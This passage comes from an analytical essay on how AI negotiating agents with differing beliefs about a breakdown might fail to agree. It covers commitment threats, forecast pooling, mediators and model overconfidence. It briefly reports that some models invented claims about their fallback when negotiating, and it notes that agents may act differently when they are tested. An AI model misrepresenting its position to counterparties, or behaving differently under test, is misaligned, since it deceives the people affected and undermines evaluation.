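He illustrates the danger with an example in which one agent demands 30 units from another and threatens damage worth 100 if it refuses. The target does not know whether the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat. It pays if it thinks the chance is above 30%, since the expected damage is then more than 30. The threatener binds itself only if it expects the target to pay. If the target puts the chance at 20% but the threatener thinks the target puts it at 40%, the threatener binds itself, the target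 refuses and the threatener does the damage. Both would have preferred any other outcome. This could not happen if they used the same figure and knew it, because the target would pay when the figure was above 30% and the threatener would not bind itself when it was below.

The threatener is wrong about what the target believes, whereas in Yildiz's models both sides know exactly how much they disagree. If the threatener had known that the target's figure was 20%, it would not have committed itself, even if its own figure was much higher. Honest disclosure would therefore prevent this conflict even if the agents' priors still differed. But a target has a strong incentive to say that it doubts the threat, so the threatener may not believe the target.

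### When shared evidence does not help

In Yildiz's model of learning, which the Florida studies build on, two optimists who watch the same events gradually come to agree. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) describes a case in which they never would. One agent proposes how to divide 100 units, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Past proposers have seen this responder refuse every offer below 20, and two explanations fit equally well. The responder may mostly dislike unfair offers, or it may mostly want a reputation for toughness that will bring better offers later.

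Now suppose the proposer is about to play a final round in which reputation is worthless. In Clifton's example, a responder that mostly dislikes unfairness would accept anything above 15, and one that mostly cares about reputation would accept anything above 5. A proposer that starts out 90% sure of the reputation explanation does best to offer just over 5, because a 90% chance of keeping 95 is worth slightly more than keeping 85 for certain. If the responder actually dislikes unfairness, it refuses and both get nothing.

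Watching more of the earlier rounds would not have helped, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in them. Two proposers with different priors could study the same record indefinitely and still make different offers. Powerful agents may likewise keep disagreeing about what would follow a breakdown, since a long record of peaceful deals contains little information about how a conflict would go. A test that separates the explanations, such as a low-stakes final round, would settle the disagreement, but an agent that benefits from a tough reputation may behave differently in the test.

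### Pooling forecasts

Suppose two printers, Ines and Karl, have agents from different developers negotiate for them over 100 units, and each printer loses 10 units if the talks break down. Ines's agent estimates her chance of winning at 0.7, and Karl's agent estimates his at 0.6. The agents therefore demand at least 60 and 50 units, so no split satisfies both. More time would not help, because each printer can submit a bid without the other's consent.

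The agents could instead pool their forecasts of Ines's chance, 0.7 and 0.4, by averaging them to get 0.55. If both agents act on the average, their demands fall to 45 and 35, and Ines can receive anything from 45 to 65. They could also weight the forecasts unequally. The table shows what happens if Ines's forecast gets more or less weight and the agents settle in the middle of the range.

| Weight on Ines's forecast | Pooled chance that Ines wins | Ines's minimum | Karl's minimum | Ines's share | Karl's share |
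|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 50% | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 1/2 | 55% | 45 | 35 | 55 | 45 |
| 2/3 | 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 70% | 60 | 20 | 70 | 30 |

Each agent prefers a rule that favours its own forecast. Ines's agent believes a breakdown is worth 60 to her, so it gains from pooling only if her forecast gets more than two-thirds of the weight. Karl's agent believes a breakdown is worth 50 to him, so it gains only if his forecast gets more than two-thirds. If the agents already have their forecasts when they discuss the rule, they will fail to agree on it for the same reason they failed to agree on a split.

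Developers could avoid this by choosing the rule before any dispute arises. At that point, neither knows whose forecast the rule will favour, and both gain if their agents avoid breakdowns. They would also have to make their agents follow the rule, because an agent that still privately believes it has a 70% chance of winning would rather fight than accept 55. People can always change their minds, but a developer may be able to build an agent that keeps to the pooled figure. The other developer would need some way to check that it does.

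Simple averaging also rewards exaggeration. If Ines's agent reports 0.9 instead of 0.7, the average rises to 0.65 and her share rises from 55 to 65. If both agents claim to be certain of winning, the average is 0.5 and they split the money equally, whatever the evidence. That still saves the 20 units a breakdown would have cost, but the stronger party gets no more than the weaker one and may refuse to take part. False reports are a real risk, since *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models invented claims about their fallback when they negotiated, o4-mini most of all.

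*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* therefore suggests a rule that does not use the agents' reports, so neither agent could gain by misreporting its belief. The developers would agree on a measure of how well a forecast fits the data both agents have seen, and both agents would adopt the forecast that scores best. But as the ultimatum example shows, several forecasts may fit the data equally well. The developers would then also have to agree on which one to use, and each might know which choice favours its own agent.

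Letting the agents discuss their forecasts until they converge would be simpler, but current models may not discuss them well. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of models became more confident as they deliberated, by about 5 points when their answer was right and 10 when it was wrong. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), pairs of models debated questions about cause and effect. Models sometimes changed their minds, but those that defended their answers against criticism did not become less confident. These agents were trying to find a correct answer together, so negotiators with opposing interests would probably find it harder to converge.

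If the disagreement comes from bias, an agent can give the case file to a copy of itself that does not know which side the agent represents, which human litigants cannot do. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of remedy for models' tendency to favour their users. Asking a model to be neutral is not enough, because once it knows what its user believes, it cannot reliably imagine how it would have answered without that knowledge. Blind copies from two developers could still disagree if the developers had given them different priors.

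### Contracts and mediators

The agents could bet on their forecasts instead of reconciling them, as litigants can with a high-low agreement. Agents can draft and price such contracts quickly, but they face the same difficulty as litigants if the only way to settle the bet is to have the fight. They would need to bet on a cheaper event that they disagree about in the same way. For example, the client might agree to grade one sample job from each printer. If both agents are as confident about the grading as about the bidding, they could agree that the printer with the better grade takes the whole contract. Ines's agent would value this at 70 and Karl's at 60, which is more than either expects from a breakdown. States or powerful AI systems may struggle to find a harmless test that both sides accept as a substitute for conflict, and the loser may refuse to honour the result.

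A neutral mediator could help if the parties trust it. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a language model that acts confidentially for both parties. Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain from a geography teacher to a small business. In half of the experiment, after a pair reached a deal, the model (GPT-4.1) interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised agreement, which took effect only if both accepted.

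In 65 of 75 pairs, both people accepted the proposal. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals. It added terms that most pairs had not discussed, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. People who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9 for the others. Some of the difference may come from the attention they received in the interview, which the other pairs did not have.

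The study addresses private information about what each party wants. A buyer who needs the domain by a certain date will hide her deadline during the talks, since the seller could use it to raise the price. Once they have agreed on a price, she can safely reveal the deadline. The model can then suggest a quick transfer that may also suit the seller.

This method does not help people who disagree about their fallback. The model steps in only after they have signed a deal, which then becomes their fallback, and both know what it contains. Pairs who failed to reach a deal received no help. Waiting for a deal makes it safe to be honest, but it also prevents the method from resolving an impasse. If the model interviewed people before they had a deal, each would again have a reason to exaggerate, because the model might suggest a better split for someone who claimed a strong fallback.

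A mediator that dealt with differing priors would have to give the parties a forecast as well as carry information between them. It would need to persuade them only partly. Suppose it put Ines's chance anywhere between the agents' figures of 40% and 70%. If each agent moved a little more than a third of the way towards the mediator's figure, their mutual optimism would fall from 30 points to below 20, and a deal would become possible. Whether they moved would depend on whether they thought the mediator was a better forecaster than they were. An agent with a different prior might treat the mediator's figure as just another opinion, particularly if the other side's developer had built the mediator.

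### Would better forecasters disagree less?

The best reason to expect few such conflicts is that if two agents both estimate the odds accurately, their estimates must be close, whatever their training. As AI systems get better at forecasting, mutual optimism should shrink until it is outweighed by the loss a breakdown would cause.

The arithmetic supports this when errors are random. Suppose the two printers' agents make independent errors that follow a bell curve. If the typical error (one standard deviation) is 20 points, their combined optimism exceeds the 20-point threshold in about 24% of disputes. That share falls to 8% with a typical error of 10 points and to about 0.2% with 5 points.

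Systematic overconfidence changes the result. *Blind Spots* (2026) suggests that agents still overrate their own chances of success, though it studied tasks rather than disputes. Models predicted whether they could solve computing tasks before they tried. GLM-5.2, the frontier model in the comparison, predicted a success rate 13 points too high on one set of tasks and 15 points too high on a harder set. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, was 38 and 41 points too high. If two agents each overrated their chance of winning a dispute by 13 points and otherwise had a typical error of only 5 points, their combined optimism would average 26 points and exceed the threshold about 80% of the time.

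The comparison gives some hope that stronger models will be less biased, but the evidence is mixed. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would succeed at, although Anthropic's Claude models did tend to improve. Several frontier models also became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. Some models became less overconfident after failing and then made better decisions, but others did not.

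The instructions an agent receives also affect how accurately it estimates its chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent that reviewed finished work predicted a 77% success rate when the true rate was 22%. Agents tended to give their most accurate estimates when the researchers told them to look for bugs, though they remained overconfident. A developer could similarly require its negotiating agent to look for flaws in its own case before refusing an offer.

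A model could forecast elections or storms very well and still misjudge its own side of a dispute. Accurate forecasting also requires feedback. Agents that handle thousands of small insurance claims can compare their estimates with the results in court, and their developers can correct any bias. Breakdowns between powerful agents would be rare, and their outcomes would depend partly on what each agent believed about the other, so neither could learn much from past cases. The argument from better forecasting is therefore more convincing for routine disputes than for the conflicts in which a breakdown would do the most damage.
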